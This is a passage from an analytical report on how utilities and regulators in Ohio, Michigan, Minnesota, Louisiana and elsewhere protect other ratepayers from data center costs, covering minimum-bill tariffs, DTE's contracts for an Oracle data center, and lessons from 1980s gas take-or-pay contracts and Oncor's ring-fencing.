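The tariff took effect on July 23, 2025. Everyone in the queue then had 45 days to request and pay for a formal study of their project, which cost $10,000 for the smallest sites and $100,000 for those of 100 megawatts or more. AEP Ohio had to make reasonable efforts to finish each study within 45 days, or 60 if the project needed regional transmission upgrades. Customers had another 60 days to sign a service contract and a second agreement that required them to repay all construction costs if they canceled the project or delayed it by more than a year. *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*, a summary by the law firm Vorys, says that anyone who missed a deadline moved to the back of the queue.

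AEP Ohio (2025) told customers in a November 2025 letter that they had requested studies for 36 sites totaling 13,022.7 megawatts by the September deadline. On February 12, 2026, the utility wrote to the commission that customers had signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

Zach Miller, AEP Ohio's director of economic development, credits the tariff with separating real projects from "tire kickers" (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disagrees. Its president, Ryan Augsburger, said the 30,000 figure, which shrank under the tariff, was a speculative claim that AEP never used for planning (The Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*).

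AEP Ohio had conceded part of this during the case, saying that the 30,000 megawatts was not certain to appear and that the proceeding was meant to find out how much would. The fall from 30,000 to 13,000 megawatts supports that account. A $100,000 fee is trivial next to the cost of a large data center, so a developer that would not pay it, or did not control a site, was probably never close to building. This step showed how weak the queue was, and a study fee with a deadline might have shown the same thing without a twelve-year contract.

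The fall from 13,000 to 5,642 megawatts is harder to interpret, because by then developers knew how much they would have to guarantee but had also just learned how long they would have to wait. According to the November letter, no project could get reliable service until a new regional line was ready, in about late 2031. A second group of projects in central Ohio, totaling 4,353 megawatts, had an estimated date of 2033. A serious company might have refused to sign because it needed power sooner. In central Ohio, 4,966 megawatts of the load that AEP Ohio studied went unsigned, which is close to the size of the 2033 group, but the reported totals don't show which projects dropped out.

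The tariff's strictest terms cover only the 5,642 megawatts, less than a third of the data center load that AEP Ohio has under contract. Customers had signed for another 12,219 megawatts before the tariff took effect, bringing the total to 17,861, well above the peak demand of all the utility's customers in recent years. The commission did not bring these earlier customers into the tariff until April 2026, and it gave them lighter terms: their minimum is 60 percent, and they keep the contract lengths and collateral they had already agreed to.

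### The manufacturers' case against the tariff

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposes the tariff because of the precedent it sets, although the tariff does not apply to factories and protects other customers from paying for data centers. *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2025) argues that the decision is discriminatory, lacks evidence and will discourage investment.

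Ohio law forbids utilities from charging customers differently for the same service under substantially the same conditions. The tariff's opponents argued that delivering a megawatt to a data center costs no more than delivering one to a steel plant, and that AEP Ohio had produced no numerical comparison of the two. They pointed out that AEP's sister company in Indiana applies its rules to every very large customer. AEP Ohio answered that the law bans only differences without a reasonable basis, and that a slump in one industry could empty many data centers at once, whereas its other customers are spread across many industries. The commission agreed. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, quotes the commission's finding that data centers carry "systematic, data center industry-wide risks". An association of large industrial users, which supported the tariff, said a data center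 will pay the same rates as any other large customer if it forecasts its needs accurately.

The dispute over evidence is largely about how many transmission lines the new data centers will need. An economist for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, estimated that 6,407 megawatts of new load with a 60 percent minimum would bring in about $2.1 billion in present value over eight years. A new extra-high-voltage line would cost customers $1.2 billion in present value over 40 years, so the lower minimum seemed ample. AEP Ohio's planner expected to need three such lines, and the economist accepted that this would change his result.

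If three lines cost three times as much as one, the total is $3.6 billion. A 60 percent minimum would raise much less than that. An 85 percent minimum would raise about $3 billion over the same eight years, and payments during the ramp would cover some or all of the difference. By this rough arithmetic, the commission's terms are about right if AEP Ohio needs three lines and stricter than necessary if it needs one.

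The manufacturers also argue that the tariff may raise other customers' bills. *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2025) cites testimony from the association's own expert that the tariff could create several billion dollars in new costs, and notes that AEP told investors that contractual minimums were increasing its revenue. The tariff is supposed to increase revenue from data centers, so the increase alone is weak evidence that other customers will pay more. The stronger concern is that a utility with guaranteed payments has less reason to look for cheaper alternatives to new lines.

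The manufacturers have appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, where the case was pending in February 2026. Schedule DCT was still in force in AEP Ohio's September 2026 tariff book.

### The August 2026 order on generation

The minimum covers only wires, so it didn't protect households from the risk that data centers would raise the price of their power. Ohio customers who don't choose a supplier get the Standard Service Offer, a default supply that the utility buys for them in auctions. If market prices rose above the auction price, a large data center could leave its supplier and join the default service. The companies that had agreed to supply that service would then have to buy much more power at the higher price. Constellation, a power supplier, argued in the 2024 case that bidders were already raising their prices to cover this risk, so everyone on the default service was paying for it.

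AEP Ohio proposed a separate auction for data centers but dropped it during settlement talks. The technology companies' settlement included a version of the auction, which the commission did not adopt. In August 2026 the commission returned to the problem, approving AEP Ohio's request for relief and ordering further protections for customers (Ford 2026, *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs*).

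The order of August 5 requires a data center to give 180 days' written notice before it joins the default service. AEP Ohio then buys power for that customer separately, and the customer pays the full cost of the purchasing process. If a data center joins without notice, the utility must demand collateral, buy the power on the spot market and charge the whole cost to that customer. These interim rules last until the commission replaces them. They apply to new data centers and to those that signed before the tariff existed, because a commission can change a tariff's terms for customers already on it.

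### Other states' designs

AEP Ohio's terms are no longer unusual. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, reviewed 55 large-load tariffs in 2026. Minimum contract lengths, minimum billing demand and collateral appear in more than two-thirds of them, according to Utility Dive. The median minimum term is 12 years among tariffs proposed since 2025, up from five years in earlier ones, the American Public Power Association reported.

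The researchers also identified five features that are spreading. Ohio's tariff already had four: paid studies, a fixed ramp, rules for shrinking a contract and an exit fee. It lacks the fifth, a "hold harmless" clause, which makes the customer cover any gap between its payments and the cost of serving it. Such a clause would settle the argument over one line or three, because the customer would owe the difference. Limiting a tariff to one type of customer, which the manufacturers object to, is the only feature in decline.

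| State | Who is covered | Minimum term | Minimum billing demand | Cost of leaving early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio (AEP Ohio) | Data centers above 25 MW | Ramp of up to 4 years, plus 8 | Up to 85% | 36 months of minimum charges, available from five years after the ramp |
| Minnesota (Xcel Energy) | New customers of 100 MW, or of 20 MW if they need major grid work | 15 years by default | 80% | A fee based on 80% of capacity |
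| Michigan (Consumers Energy) | Customers of 100 MW, including smaller sites under common ownership | 15 years | 80% | The minimum bill for every remaining month |
| Pennsylvania (model tariff) | Customers above 50 MW, or 100 MW in total | 5 years, as staff proposed | 80%, as staff proposed | A termination fee, as staff proposed |

Michigan's terms are stricter than Ohio's in three ways. The exit fee covers every month left on the contract, though the utility must try to reduce it by finding another user for the capacity, according to National Law Review's *MPSC Approves Consumers Energy Tariff for Large Data Centers* (2025). At the example's price, a 100-megawatt customer leaving after year nine would owe $46.1 million, almost twice the Ohio figure. Before each large customer starts service, Consumers Energy must also show the commission that other customers are not paying the costs of connecting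 it. Finally, a parent company's guarantee doesn't count toward the collateral, which is half the exit fee. At signing, that is about the same share of the contract's minimum charges as in Ohio.

Pennsylvania's model is much weaker in law. Its terms are only guidance for utilities that later file their own tariffs, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Releases Final Order Establishing First-of-Its-Kind Large Load Model Tariff Framework* (2026). The five-year term and 80 percent minimum come from the staff draft, which Lindemann's *Database of Emerging Large-Load Tariffs (DELTa)* (2026) summarized before the final order. A data center has no duty under the model until its utility files a tariff and the commission approves it.

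### Conditions that are not about price

AEP Ohio's tariff also regulates conduct. Every data center must promise in writing to follow technical rules, such as not switching its load on and off in ways that disturb the grid's frequency. The utility can disconnect a customer that breaks them. Operators of portable data centers must also swear, under penalty of perjury, that they have no ties to a foreign adversary. If AEP Ohio believes in good faith that such a statement is false, it may cut off power immediately. Disconnection is faster and harsher than a bill, and the utility can use it without first proving a loss.

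Minnesota uses the same method for clean energy. State law requires very large customers to pay the full costs they create, and it requires utilities to serve them in ways consistent with the state's renewable and carbon-free electricity standards. Under the rules announced by the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission (2026), Xcel must show for each new customer that the power it supplies will meet those standards without slowing the state's progress. This requirement applies to the utility, but a data center that wants service has to accept an arrangement that meets it.

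Oregon also relies on statute. House Bill 3546, the POWER Act of 2025, requires regulators to put data centers above 20 megawatts in a separate customer class, with contracts of at least ten years and minimum payments. An older law, House Bill 2021, requires the state's two largest investor-owned utilities to cut emissions from the power they sell by 80 percent by 2030 and 100 percent by 2040. Those cuts are measured from a fixed historical baseline, so serving a new data center doesn't raise a utility's emissions limit.

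Michigan's commission faced a similar choice in the Consumers Energy case, where one question was whether data centers should have to submit plans for buying clean power. Environmental groups and clean energy companies took part in the case. The commission postponed addressing data centers' effect on the state's clean energy standards because it considered the financial protections more urgent.

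## The Michigan contracts for the Oracle and OpenAI data center

Consumers Energy first asked the Michigan commission to approve its data center tariff without a hearing. Several parties objected, and the commission opened an expedited contested case, according to National Law Review. In December 2025, six weeks after ruling on that tariff, the commission approved two special contracts for a 1.4-gigawatt data center in Saline Township without a contested case. The Michigan Court of Appeals must now decide whether that was lawful.

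The data center is part of Stargate, OpenAI's building program. OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy, but it signed neither contract. Both contracts are between DTE Electric, a utility with more than two million customers, and Green Chile Ventures LLC, an Oracle subsidiary.

### Seven weeks from request to approval

Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Related Digital announced the project on October 30, 2025. The next day DTE Electric (2025) asked the commission for fast *ex parte* approval, meaning a decision without a hearing for other parties. It soon withdrew that filing and submitted another on November 3, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission (2026). DTE wanted an answer by December 5, as reported in WHMI's *AG Nessel, Environmentalists Call for Full Public Hearings on DTE’s Data Center*.

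Attorney General Dana Nessel, a group of large industrial customers and several environmental organizations asked for a contested case. The commission instead held an online forum on December 3, where the public could comment but nobody could question a witness under oath. Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who had appointed all three commissioners, wrote in support of the contracts. The commission approved them with conditions on December 18, 48 days after DTE's first filing. Most major cases take about ten months, according to Earthjustice's *Groups Ask Court to Overturn Rushed Approval of DTE’s Oracle Data Center*.

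Michigan law allows this shortcut only if a rate change "will not result in an increase in the cost of service" to the utility's customers. The Michigan Public Service Commission found that the contracts met that test. In *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025), it said it routinely uses the process for special contracts, including recent ones for Ford, Fiat Chrysler and the University of Michigan.

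### What Oracle's subsidiary agreed to

Green Chile already qualified for D11, DTE's standard rate for large customers. Its supply contract keeps D11's prices, which the commission can change in later rate cases, and adds stricter terms.

| Term | Standard D11 rate | Green Chile's supply contract |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 years for a new customer above 1 MW | About 19 years, to February 28, 2045, with two optional ten-year renewals |
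| Minimum billing demand | 65% for power supply and 50% for distribution, by DTE's account | 80% for both |
| Payment for leaving early | None stated | Minimum charges up to the tenth year at full load, and never less than 24 months' worth |
| Collateral | None in the rate schedule | A parent company's guarantee, plus a letter of credit if the parent's credit rating requires one |

DTE expects the minimum to bring in about $230 million a year. This minimum covers more than the one in AEP Ohio's tariff, because DTE owns power plants and the minimum applies to its charges for generating capacity as well as for local wires. Green Chile pays extra for fuel, but only when it uses power.

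The 19-year term guarantees far fewer than 19 years of minimum payments. Green Chile plans to reach full load in December 2027, so it would make more than 17 years of minimum payments, or about $3.9 billion, if it stayed for the full term. If the contract ended after eight years at full load, Green Chile would owe another 24 months of charges, for a total of ten years' worth. DTE puts the guaranteed minimum at $2.3 billion, less than 60 percent of the full-term amount. A Consumers Energy customer owes the minimum bill for every month left on its contract, which makes it hard to accept the commission's description of the DTE terms as the strongest protections in the nation.

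The second contract covers batteries. DTE does not have enough generating capacity to serve the data center in every season, so it will add up to 1,383 megawatts of energy storage, matching the data center's maximum load. Green Chile pays the full cost of each project for 15 years and receives whatever the batteries earn in the wholesale market. It cannot end this contract voluntarily, and if it defaults it owes all the remaining payments.

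The commission added a condition that if DTE ever has to cut off customers to prevent a grid failure, it must reduce or interrupt the data center's supply first. Michigan has not had a forced cutoff for lack of generation since its regional power market began, so the rule may never be used. It is still the clearest duty in the order, because anyone could check the sequence of disconnections afterward to see whether DTE had obeyed it.

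### What outsiders cannot read

The public version of the supply contract gives only the titles of several important parts, including the schedule for increasing the data center's load, the letter of credit amounts and the form of the parent guarantee. The storage contract is also heavily redacted, according to the *Brief of Appellants* (2026) by Michigan Environmental Council, Natural Resources Defense Council, and Sierra Club. DTE described the main terms in written testimony, but no witness swore to it or answered questions about it.

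The commission and its staff read the full contracts on a view-only website that DTE controlled, under a nondisclosure agreement, and never received copies. They used the same website to examine the analysis behind DTE's central claim, that the data center would save other customers money. The groups say nobody can check the formulas in such a model without opening it in its original software. Neither the contracts nor the analysis is in the case record, so the judges reviewing the decision cannot consult them.

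DTE published a summary comparing rates with and without the data center, but it lists no inputs or assumptions. According to the summary, delivery charges would rise for customers who buy electricity from another supplier and pay DTE only to deliver it, and these customers would get no share of the savings on generation.

DTE must also report each year on whether the promised savings have appeared. The commission allowed it to file those reports under seal.

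### Two sentences about who pays

DTE had 30 days to accept the commission's conditions or apply again through a contested case. The most important condition required Green Chile's payments to cover the costs of serving it so that those costs "are not covered by other customers" (quoted in Mathews 2026, *AG Files Motion To Reopen "Conditional Approval" Of DTE Data Center Contracts*). In its acceptance letter of January 15, 2026, DTE instead wrote that "aggregate revenues generated by the customer will cover the costs to serve them". It also reserved the right to challenge later rulings and to withdraw its acceptance if the conditions changed.

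Nessel objected that "aggregate" could mean the total over 19 years, which would let DTE charge other customers for the data center's costs in the early years. In a hypothetical case where the data center costs $120 million a year to serve but its payments start low because it is still growing, DTE could charge other customers for the early shortfall.

| Year | Cost to serve | Data center pays | Difference |
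|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 million | $40 million | −$80 million |
| 2 | $120 million | $90 million | −$30 million |
| 3 to 19, each year | $120 million | $130 million | +$10 million |
| Total | $2,280 million | $2,340 million | +$60 million |

Over 19 years the data center pays $60 million more than it costs, so DTE's sentence is true. The commission's sentence also seems to be met, since it sets no period for comparing payments with costs. But other customers could have to cover $110 million in the first two years. Even if they received all the later surplus, they would not get that money back until the end of year 13. At 7 percent interest, they would never fully recover it and would end up about $16 million worse off in today's money. A family that left DTE's territory in year three would have helped cover the shortfall without being repaid.

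The costs also come early. DTE expects to spend $300 million on a substation and $200 million on transmission upgrades. The landlord is contributing $40 million, and DTE plans to recover the rest of the substation's cost through its general rates. The two projects would add about $65 million to what DTE collects from customers in the first year, and less in later years. Under DTE's standard policy, a customer as large as Green Chile gets an allowance of about $760 million toward its connection, so it owes nothing up front for the substation.

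How long any shortfall lasts depends on the timing of rate cases. DTE plans for the data center to reach full load within a year, although Green Chile may delay this by up to 12 months. DTE's witness had testified in a rate case in each year from 2022 to 2025. At that pace, customers' bills would quickly reflect both the new costs and the data center's payments. DTE recovers transmission costs through a surcharge on each kilowatt-hour, so an idle data center would pay none of the surcharge. Other customers would pay it and would have to wait for a rate case to credit them with Green Chile's minimum payments.

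In March, the commission ruled that DTE's wording "does not change or somehow endanger the cost allocations" in its order, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General’s Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026). It did not add "in every year" to its condition, which could have settled the argument. Nessel concluded that the commission may have intended to allow early subsidies all along.

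### A condition and a caution

The environmental groups argue that the condition would be hard to enforce even if its wording were clear. The order sets no proceeding for comparing the cost of serving the data center with what it pays, and no consequence if the payments fall short. Green Chile did not sign the acceptance letter. The groups add that the supply contract is, by its own terms, the parties' entire agreement, so the commission's condition cannot make Green Chile pay for anything the contract leaves out.

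DTE Electric's contract includes the utility's published rates "as may be amended from time to time", so the commission can still raise what Green Chile pays by changing the D11 rate. But other large customers also use D11, and a general increase would raise their bills too. To raise only the data center's rates, the commission would probably have to create a separate class or rate for it.

The order also covers who bears the costs if Green Chile defaults and its collateral runs out. According to the commission's press release, the approval was conditional on DTE bearing any costs it could not recover from Green Chile. The order itself, as quoted in the groups' brief, "specifically cautions" DTE that it will be responsible. The groups asked whether this caution was a condition, and the commission declined to clarify. In its letter, DTE accepted only "the conditions".

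A commission does not need a utility's consent to refuse a rate increase, so a future one could hold DTE to the caution. It could also decide not to, for fear of weakening the utility, as Kentucky's regulators did in the Big Rivers case. Unlike Big Rivers, DTE's parent company has shareholders who could take a loss, but a default on this scale could cost billions of dollars. In *Attorney General Petitions MPSC for Rehearing on DTE Data Center Special Contracts* (2026), Michigan Attorney General Nessel questioned whether DTE could serve as a financial backstop at all.

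### Refused rehearings, then the appeals

Nessel and the environmental groups asked the commission to rehear the case in January 2026, and she later moved to reopen it over DTE's acceptance letter. The commission refused on March 27. According to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC goes big on batteries* (2026), it found that the petitioners lacked standing and had not identified any error or new evidence that would justify a rehearing. They lacked standing because the commission had decided the case without a hearing, so they had never become parties to it.

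On the same day, the commission approved the first 332 megawatts of batteries, again without a contested case. But it stated in its order that it was not approving any method of dividing or recovering the costs, which it would review in a later rate case.

Any "party in interest" can appeal to the state's courts, whether or not it took part before the commission. Nessel, the three environmental groups and the Great Lakes Renewable Energy Association appealed. Nessel and the three groups filed their main briefs on August 6. The court has consolidated their appeals, according to Davidson (2026), and no ruling had been reported by early December.

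The legal dispute is about the words "will not result in". The commission relies on a 1997 decision in which the Court of Appeals allowed a discount for one large customer, Upjohn, without a hearing. The court reasoned that approving the contract did not itself raise anyone's rates, and that other customers would get a full hearing if the utility later tried to recover the lost revenue from them. The commission interprets the decision as permitting fast-track approval even when a contract will probably lead to a request for higher rates.

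The Michigan Environmental Council, Natural Resources Defense Council, and Sierra Club answer that the Upjohn discount might never have cost other customers anything, whereas DTE has listed hundreds of millions of dollars in new spending that it intends to recover from all customers. They also point out that the 1997 court deferred to the commission's reading of the statute, a practice the Michigan Supreme Court ended in 2008. Nessel makes a related argument, that DTE's own filing projects a higher cost of service for some customers, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026). Her argument may be the hardest for the commission to answer because it does not depend on the secret analysis.

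The commission's best defense is that the special contracts secured much more than ordinary D11 service, which Green Chile could have requested with a five-year contract and a lower minimum. A commission spokesman, Matt Helms, told Davidson that staff had thoroughly reviewed the unredacted contracts and that other customers would save $300 million a year. DTE says it followed the established process and that its contracts offer some of the best customer protections in the country.

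The savings figure of almost $300 million is for 2029, the peak year in DTE's projection. The projected benefit starts near zero in 2026 and begins to fall after the peak. Some benefit is plausible because the minimum payments of $230 million a year are well above the $65 million first-year cost of the substation and transmission work. But DTE gave no cost for the renewable power it must add to meet state law as its sales grow. If it met the whole requirement with solar, it would need about 3.2 gigawatts, more than all the solar it owns now.

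The commission had an alternative to D11 and a secret deal, a large-load tariff like the one it had just approved for Consumers Energy. It ordered DTE to propose such a tariff within 90 days, but the tariff will not apply to the Saline Township site.

Nessel wants the court to void the approval and send the contracts back for a contested case. Construction was already under way in June, so a victory might come too late to change the project much, but it could still change who pays for it. It would also affect later deals. The commission has since approved DTE's contracts for a 1-gigawatt Google data center in Van Buren Township (Allnutt, *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center*, 2026), and Nessel has sought a rehearing in that case too (The Alpena News, *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE’s Google data center contracts*, 2026).

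### When the signatory is a subsidiary

Green Chile leases the Saline Township site from a company connected to Related Digital, so it will not own the land. If Green Chile stopped paying, DTE could sue it for billions of dollars and recover little. Its contract with DTE expressly bars claims by third parties, including DTE's other customers.

A parent guarantee lets the utility collect from the parent company if its subsidiary defaults, but the parent may not be able to pay by then. The most likely reason to abandon an AI data center is a slump in demand for AI computing, which would also hurt Oracle. A letter of credit is safer because a bank has to pay even if Oracle can't.

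The commission had accepted this reasoning in the Consumers Energy case, when it refused parent guarantees as a standard form of collateral. The two rulings could be consistent if the commission had examined Oracle's credit and found it strong enough. The environmental groups say the commission never did the analysis its earlier order called for. They cited press reports of financial trouble at Oracle, and a Sierra Club organizer quoted by Earthjustice called the project's backing "barely investment grade".

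Consumers Energy requires collateral equal to half the exit fee. Under the same rule, DTE's contract at full load would need about $1.15 billion in cash or letters of credit. If a bank charged 1.5 percent a year for a letter of credit covering the full amount, Green Chile would pay about $17 million annually, on top of minimum charges of $230 million. That is a real expense, but probably not enough to stop a project of this size.

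DTE's contract requires a letter of credit if the parent's credit rating is too low, but the public cannot see what rating triggers the requirement or how large the letter must be. A requirement that starts only after a downgrade would force Oracle to obtain the letter just as banks were becoming reluctant to lend to it.

The published clauses on ownership offer partial protection. A company that takes over Green Chile by merger inherits its obligations, and Green Chile generally needs DTE's consent to transfer the contract. But it does not need DTE's consent to sell shares in itself to investors who are financing the project. Green Chile would still owe the money after such a sale. Whether Oracle would still guarantee it depends on the text of the guarantee, which is not public.

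### When the contract ends before the plant is paid off

Stranded costs can arise without any default, as with the $225 million left on the power line described in the first section. Entergy Louisiana's agreement with Meta carries the same risk on a larger scale. In August 2025 Louisiana regulators allowed the utility to build three gas plants, at a cost of about $3.2 billion, to supply a Meta data center in Richland Parish. The agreement lasts 15 years, but gas plants of this kind usually run for 30 years or more.

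If Entergy recovered the cost evenly over 30 years, about $1.6 billion would remain unrecovered when the agreement ended, or $2 billion if it recovered the cost over 40 years. If Meta renewed, no cost would be stranded, but Meta could demand a lower price because Entergy would have already built the plants and would need a buyer. If Meta left, Entergy would have to find other customers for the power or ask regulators to let it collect the balance from all its customers.

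A utility can fairly reply that the plants will still be useful, because older plants will have closed by then and demand may have grown enough to need the capacity. But households would bear the risk that this forecast is wrong, because Meta would have no obligation left after the 15 years, however high its minimum payments had been.

DTE's storage contract avoids the problem because Green Chile pays for each project for 15 years from the day it starts operating, the same period over which DTE depreciates the batteries. The same approach would cost Meta more each year, because depreciating $3.2 billion over 15 years takes about $213 million a year, compared with $107 million over 30. Alternatively, the contract could require a departing customer to pay the plants' remaining book value. Meta would then keep the lower annual charge and pay nothing extra if it stayed.

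## Two older tests: 1980s gas contracts and the Texas utility Oncor

AEP Ohio's tariff and DTE's contracts for the Saline Township data center both date from 2025. Neither has yet been tested by a slump in demand for AI computing or the sale of a company that signed, so the best evidence on how such terms hold up comes from older cases.

Two of those cases largely separate the risks. When the US natural gas market reversed in the 1980s, long contracts came under strain while mostly the same companies stayed on both sides. At Oncor, which runs the power lines in Dallas and much of north and west Texas, business stayed steady while the owner went bankrupt and four buyers tried to take the owner's place.

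### Gas that pipelines had to pay for

In the 1970s, interstate pipelines bought gas from producers and resold it to local utilities. Federal price ceilings had caused shortages, and after Congress began to loosen the ceilings in 1978, pipelines hurried to secure supplies. They could not bid above the legal price, so they also competed by promising to pay for large minimum volumes.

These were take-or-pay contracts, also known as minimum-take contracts. *Settlements of Gas Contract Disputes* (Dial, 1992), a paper by a federal official who dealt with their aftermath, describes them as much alike across the industry. If a pipeline could not take the gas "for whatever reason", as District Judge Cobb put it in one of the later lawsuits, it had to pay the producer as if it had. The minimum it had to take or pay for was typically a percentage of a volume such as what the wells could deliver. Most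 contracts also let the pipeline collect later any gas it had paid for but not taken.

Suppose a producer's wells can deliver 10 million units of gas a year (a unit is a thousand cubic feet) at $5 each, and the pipeline must pay for at least 80 percent of that amount. The pipeline owes at least $40 million a year. If its customers want only 4 million units, it pays $20 million for those and another $20 million for gas that stays in the ground.

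### The market turns, and so do the rules

By the summer of 1981 a gas surplus was spreading, and some pipelines expected to make large payments for gas they would not take, according to FERC. Recession and high prices had cut demand, while prices under many contracts kept rising. In *Texas Eastern Transmission Corporation*, Judge Williams later traced the pipelines' "huge take-or-pay liabilities" to contracts that committed them to prices the market no longer supported.

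Federal rules made the pipelines' position worse. Local utilities owed the pipelines minimum bills, which should have passed the risk along. In 1984 FERC's Order 380 removed from those bills the cost of gas that a utility did not take. Utilities could then buy less, but the pipelines still owed the producers. The order is an awkward precedent for anyone relying on a minimum bill today, because a regulator canceled much of what customers owed in order to help them.

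Pipelines tried to sell the surplus cheaply to factories that could switch fuels. According to Resources' *A Big Change for Natural Gas*, these programs ended on November 1, 1985, after a federal appeals court ruled that they could not continue because captive customers lacked equal access to them.

FERC had issued Order 436 three weeks earlier. *Restructuring the Natural Gas Industry* (Griggs, 1986) describes it as a response to the partial end of price controls that January and to distortions that had been growing since the early 1980s. A pipeline that chose to carry gas for others under the order had to carry it for everyone on equal terms. A utility or factory could then buy cheap gas directly from a producer and pay the pipeline only for transport, which left the pipeline's own expensive gas without a buyer.

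By May 1987 interstate pipelines faced take-or-pay obligations of $6.78 billion, according to *The Natural Gas Industry* (1987), a paper from the Washington law firm Ross, Marsh & Foster. In the later 1980s, a backlog still remained after $3.5 billion of settlements.

### Why the courts did not rescue the pipelines

Pipelines that stopped paying offered several defenses. Some invoked force majeure, the clause that excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing, and argued that the collapse in demand was such an event. Some claimed commercial impracticability, a doctrine that excuses a seller, and by extension sometimes a buyer, when an unforeseen change makes performance vastly more burdensome. Others argued that having to pay for gas they never received was a penalty, which contract law does not enforce.

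These defenses mostly failed when judges ruled on them. In 1987 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a take-or-pay clause was not a penalty because it gave the pipeline a choice between two ways of performing. The court said the producer bore the drilling risk and the pipeline bore the market risk. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1988 when it refused to treat a fall in demand as force majeure.

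A change in the law was a stronger defense than a change in price. In 1985 another federal appeals court excused a New Mexico potash company from payments under its gas contract because new state air rules had forced it to adopt a process that used less gas.

So the contracts were enforceable, and producers who went to trial had a good chance of winning. Most settled anyway.

### Why producers took less than they were owed

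Lawsuits took years, and in the meantime producers needed cash and depended on pipelines to get their gas to market. Some pipelines also owed money to so many producers that they could not have paid them all in full. Columbia Gas Transmission filed for bankruptcy in 1991, largely because of its high-priced gas contracts. Bankruptcy law lets a company reject such contracts, leaving the other side with a claim for damages that is usually unsecured.

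The settlements were mainly buy-outs, in which the pipeline paid a lump sum to end the contract, and buy-downs, in which the contract continued with a lower price or a smaller minimum purchase. Many terms were confidential, so the average discount is uncertain, but accounts of the period commonly put payments at 10 to 20 cents per dollar of accumulated liability.

That figure makes the producers' loss look larger than it was. The pipeline in the example owes $20 million for untaken gas. If the producer accepts 15 cents on the dollar, or $3 million, to release the pipeline, it can sell the 4 million units elsewhere. At a market price of $2.50, it earns another $10 million, for a total of $13 million. If it had collected the full $20 million, it would still have owed the pipeline the gas.

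### How customers came to pay part of the bill

In *Associated Gas Distributors v. FERC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the substance of Order 436 but sent it back to FERC. The court found that the commission had done too little about liabilities that open access was likely to increase, even though a 1985 revision of the order, *Regulation of Natural Gas Pipelines After Partial Wellhead Decontrol*, had included a part on buy-outs. In August 1987, FERC readopted the rules on an interim basis as Order 500, with two additions.

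Under the first, a pipeline could refuse to carry a producer's gas unless the producer agreed to credit that gas against what the pipeline owed it under take-or-pay contracts. Producers who wanted access to the new open market therefore had to give up part of their old claim.

The other addition divided the cost of settlements between pipelines and their customers. A pipeline that agreed to absorb between 25 and 50 percent could recover an equal amount from its customers through a fixed charge and seek the rest through a surcharge on each unit of gas it sold or carried. On a $15 million settlement, a pipeline that absorbed 25 percent would pay $3.75 million, bill customers a fixed $3.75 million and try to collect the remaining $7.5 million through the surcharge. If it absorbed half, customers would owe a fixed $7.5 million and no surcharge.

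FERC then had to decide which customers would pay the fixed charge. It allowed pipelines to bill each utility according to how far its purchases had fallen in earlier years. Customers objected that this amounted to a new charge for gas they had already bought, or declined to buy, at the published price. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 1989, applying the same rule that stops an electric utility from charging anything but its filed rate. The Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that FERC's orders only changed future rates to reflect the current cost of settling. The Supreme Court declined the case, and FERC had to find other ways to divide the fixed charge.

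The courts did not always require FERC to deal with take-or-pay immediately. In a 1991 opinion by Justice White on a related order about gas prices, the Supreme Court held that FERC could leave the problem to a separate proceeding.

### Part payment

After the gas market fell, the contracts still gave producers a claim that courts would uphold, and producers traded it for cash, release from the contract or access to pipelines. A producer without a take-or-pay clause had nothing comparable to trade. But very few pipelines performed the contracts as written, so a valuation at face value in 1981 would have been far too high.

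Utilities could fare worse than the gas producers did. Gas that one buyer refuses can be sold to another at a lower price, but a substation built for a data center may have no other customer nearby, so a utility that settled for 15 cents on the dollar would recover little else. Utilities do hold better security. AEP Ohio's collateral starts at several times the share that gas producers commonly recovered, but it shrinks each year, so the protection depends heavily on when the slump comes.

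A general slump also changes how regulators behave. When many pipelines were in trouble at once, FERC rewrote the rules for all of them. AEP Ohio warned of the same pattern among data centers. In the gas case, the companies that could not meet their contracts had captive customers, and regulators let them pass on part of the cost. With data centers, the captive customers belong to the utility, which is owed the money. If a utility settled for much less than it was owed, the state commission would also have to decide whether customers should bear part of the loss. It could limit the damage by setting in advance how much of any discount the utility's shareholders must bear.

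### A fence around Oncor

In 2007 investors led by the private equity firms KKR and TPG and the bank Goldman Sachs bought TXU, a Dallas company that owned power plants, a retail electricity business and Oncor. The $44 billion deal (Laughlin 2014, *How TXU's 'bankrupt' owners could still win*) relied heavily on debt, and the investors renamed the parent Energy Future Holdings.

The deal did not involve a direct sale of Oncor's stock, and the buyers chose to ask the Texas commission to find it in the public interest, according to the application by Oncor and Texas Energy Future Holdings. The purchase closed in October 2007, before the commission ruled. The commission's power over the buyers came from a state law that let it hold them to commitments they had made. They had made those commitments in a settlement with commission staff, cities, industrial customers and consumer advocates, according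 to the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order on Rehearing*, issued in April 2008. The commission decided that it could enforce only those directly related to the utility.

Most of them were ring-fencing rules, which separate a company's assets, debts and board from those of its owner. The Texas terms covered the risks that a failing owner would drain a healthy subsidiary's cash through dividends, borrow against its assets or pull it into bankruptcy court.

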